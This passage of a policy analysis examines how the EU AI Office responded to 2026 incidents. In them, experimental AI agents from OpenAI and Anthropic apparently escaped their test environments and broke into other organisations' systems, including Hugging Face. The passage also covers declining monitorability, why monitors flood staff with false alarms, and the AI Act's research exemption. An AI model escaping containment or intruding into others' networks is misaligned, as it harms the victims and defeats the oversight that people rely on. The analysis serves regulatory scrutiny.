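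On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news report published that day. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that several Chinese companies had also received them. The requests to the Chinese companies matter because those developers haven't signed the Code.

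That announcement was probably not a new step. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, nearly the same subjects she had given in August. Some of the October coverage may only have revealed who had received the August letters.

The Commission does seem to have sent a second round of requests, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests in October about the breaches themselves. Members of the Scientific Panel also supplied questions after their special meeting on 9 October, so any request that used them must have gone out later. The Office therefore probably sent its most specific questions between 9 October (day 80) and the end of the month (day 102).

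Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was by then investigating both companies. But on 4 December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

### What the Office asked

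The questions are the best public evidence of how well the Office understands the incidents. The full letters are confidential, but officials and journalists have described several of the subjects raised.

| Subject | What the Office wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Theft | How the provider stops people, or an AI, from stealing the model |
| Containment | Whether models run in environments they can't break out of |
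| Outside evaluators | How much access they get |
| Outside safety advice | What the provider does with it |
| Use after release | How the provider monitors what people do with the model |
| The breaches | What happened, and whether any organisation based in the EU was among the victims |
| Monitorability | Whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor |

The containment question is the most relevant to the summer's events, and Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests included it (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The theft question is also more up to date than it looks, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that the Commission wanted to prevent both humans and AI from stealing a model.

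The question about monitorability is the strongest sign of technical understanding. The loss of monitorability was easy to miss in GPT-6 Astra's system card, which also reported a fall in rule violations. The European Commission put it on the agenda of the panel's special meeting, 36 days after Astra's release, and then asked both companies about it. The same agenda included recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, four weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

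But the Office had help, since the system card was public, commentators had already discussed it, and panel members supplied some of the questions. The episode shows that the Office and the panel together can spot a technical warning within weeks, though not that Office staff would find one in a confidential Model Report that nobody outside had read.

The Office could now follow up on how well monitoring works in practice. Anselm Küsters of cep, a European policy research centre, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor able to spot misbehaviour in a single record of an agent's work may still be unable to raise a useful alarm across millions of records. If a company's agents produced a million records a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get 1,000 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, checking them would occupy about 42 people. The Office should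 therefore ask how many alarms the monitor raised before each incident, how many a person looked at, and how soon.

The question about EU victims reflects less well on the system, because under the Code a provider's first incident report should already identify the victims. If the Office still had to ask in October, either the companies hadn't filed such reports, perhaps because they thought the Act didn't apply, or the reports hadn't identified the victims. In both cases the Office used a formal request to get information it should have had in July.

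### Does the Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had a possible legal defence, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). According to the Act's introduction, as described on the same site, the law should support innovation and respect scientific freedom. But the drafters probably didn't have in mind an experiment that breaks into another company.

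The argument that the exemption applies is strongest for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. Küsters concludes that the incident therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

On the other side are several arguments of uneven strength.

- **A released model took part.** The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, is available in Europe. OpenAI therefore has duties for that model, whatever the status of the other one. This is the simplest argument, though OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol in a different form or that Sol played a minor part.
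- **The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions.** An agent inside another company's network is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, which fits an accidental escape poorly.
- **Internal use may count as placing a model on the market.** The Commission told MLex (2026) that it might, and that it would assess each incident separately. In its earlier guidance, the European Commission had already refused models with systemic risk the exception for purely internal use. That guidance, though, dealt with models a company builds into its own products.
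- **Some duties begin before release.** It would be odd for the Act to make a provider notify the Commission of a model still in development and then ignore everything the model does until launch.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge the company's precautions rather than the break-in itself. This argument may be easier to defend for models already on sale, because the provider has to keep assessing their risks.

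Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act changed if a broad reading of the exemption is correct. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Act couldn't leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that gets out. They are right about the practical problem, because a company's most capable models are usually the ones it is still testing. A broad exemption would remove those models from supervision when the company knows least about them.

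The dispute matters more for penalties than for gathering information. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Office can ask how they contain and monitor their models when assessing whether those products comply. It can be less confident that a fine for something an unreleased model did in a laboratory would survive a court challenge.

### Where the 136 days went

The Commission's December statement came 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in that period.

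| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 2 August | 12 | The Commission could ask questions but couldn't compel answers |
| 2 August to 24 August | 22 | The Office prepared its first requests |
| 24 August to 9 October | 46 | OpenAI released Astra, the wiki case became public, and the panel met |
| 9 October to 4 December | 56 | The Office asked about the breaches and assessed the replies |

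Missing powers therefore explain less than a tenth of the delay. Pisonero Hernández quotes Virkkunen as explaining in June that answers and model access would become mandatory only from August. That was true, but it no longer justified the delay from day 12. The rules for evaluations and fines took effect slightly later, on 10 August, but the Office could send a request without them.

The Commission had also planned for its year without enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months. The wiki episode happened in the spring, when an alert was unlikely or impossible.

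Late reporting explains much of the delay in the wiki case, where nobody assigned to watch the agents caught them. It probably explains little in the two summer cases if the companies did tell the Commission before they told the public. But the reports could still have been vague. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' finding that the Office sent its requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The later question about EU victims supports that account.

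The doubt about the research exemption is a plausible reason for the wait since October, when the Commission had to consider whether a formal case would survive in court. It can't explain the first 34 days, because it didn't stop the Office from asking questions. The evidence here is indirect and comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources and the Commission's remarks to MLex.

Limited expertise is the hardest cause to test. The questions were sensible, which counts against this explanation. But the panel had existed since 1 June, and the Office didn't convene the special meeting until day 80. With enough specialists of its own, the Office might have asked about the breaches in August. If it knew it lacked them, it could have called the panel in July. The small safety unit also had other replies to read, since the Commission had written to many companies at once.

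Legal caution best explains the order of the Office's steps. It began with dialogue, accepted voluntary documents, sent "simple" requests and then asked more specific questions. This is a good way to build a case that a judge will uphold, but it is slow because each step starts only after the previous one is finished. The Commission could have started an evaluation alongside the questions, which would also have given it the power to order better safeguards.

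The evidence so far suggests that the delay is due more to insufficient documents and legal caution than to missing powers. The exemption may explain why the Commission hasn't opened a case. Outsiders can't yet distinguish a lack of expertise from a lack of staff.

OpenAI responded fastest. It paused the development and testing of its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks and tightened its security, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an entry dated 19 August. It then released Astra on day 44, ten days after the Office's first requests, so the Office had very little time to find any reason in the incident to delay the release.

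### How the Digital Services Act began

The Commission last began enforcing a comparable law with the Digital Services Act. The rules for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year.

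By that standard, the AI Office isn't late. On 4 December it had held its enforcement powers for 124 days, so a case opened later that month would have taken only slightly longer to open than the one against X. The Office also has a smaller team. But the providers' duties under the AI Act had applied for a year before August 2026, and the Office had spent that year talking to the providers, so it should have known the leading companies' procedures better than the platforms team knew X's.

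Evidence is also harder to get in an AI case. Anyone can look at posts and advertisements on X, and researchers and journalists had been collecting them for years. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complains that almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face case comes from the company responsible. An AI case therefore depends much more on how honestly and precisely the provider answers.

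Christoph argues that the early platform cases had an effect before any fine, because companies that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission use its powers. The same could happen here, which would help because fines are slow. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the case opened. At that pace, a fine for the summer's incidents would arrive around the end of 2028, long after customers had stopped using the models involved.

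### Is the Office doing enough?

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry in Ireland, thinks the Office's tools are too weak. He told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models in the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described that power when it took effect. Scannell also objected that a restriction might achieve little if people can still reach the model online. This is more persuasive, especially for models whose weights are public.

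The Commission says enforcement has begun. In Dublin, Virkkunen said it was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. In the interview reported by Inside IT, she warned that competition could push companies to release products they hadn't tested enough, and said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She also suspected that some of the industry's warnings were marketing. Three organisations and Hugging Face can confirm that the break-ins happened, though it is reasonable to suspect a press release of being marketing.

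She added that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity. The three incidents support this, and cybersecurity is the field the safety unit knows best. But when an agent breaks into a computer, it leaves logs and a victim likely to complain, so the Office is also most likely to hear about this kind of risk. It can't conclude from a summer of hacking cases that nothing is happening in other fields.

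If the Commission opens formal cases, it will probably spend much of the next year arguing about the exemption. It could get something useful sooner by negotiating binding commitments with both companies at the same time. For instance, OpenAI could commit to report within five days any agent that leaves its test environment, even if the model is not on sale and nobody can show harm. That would have covered both the wiki and Hugging Face incidents. OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse, because it has already said that the industry needs common standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework.
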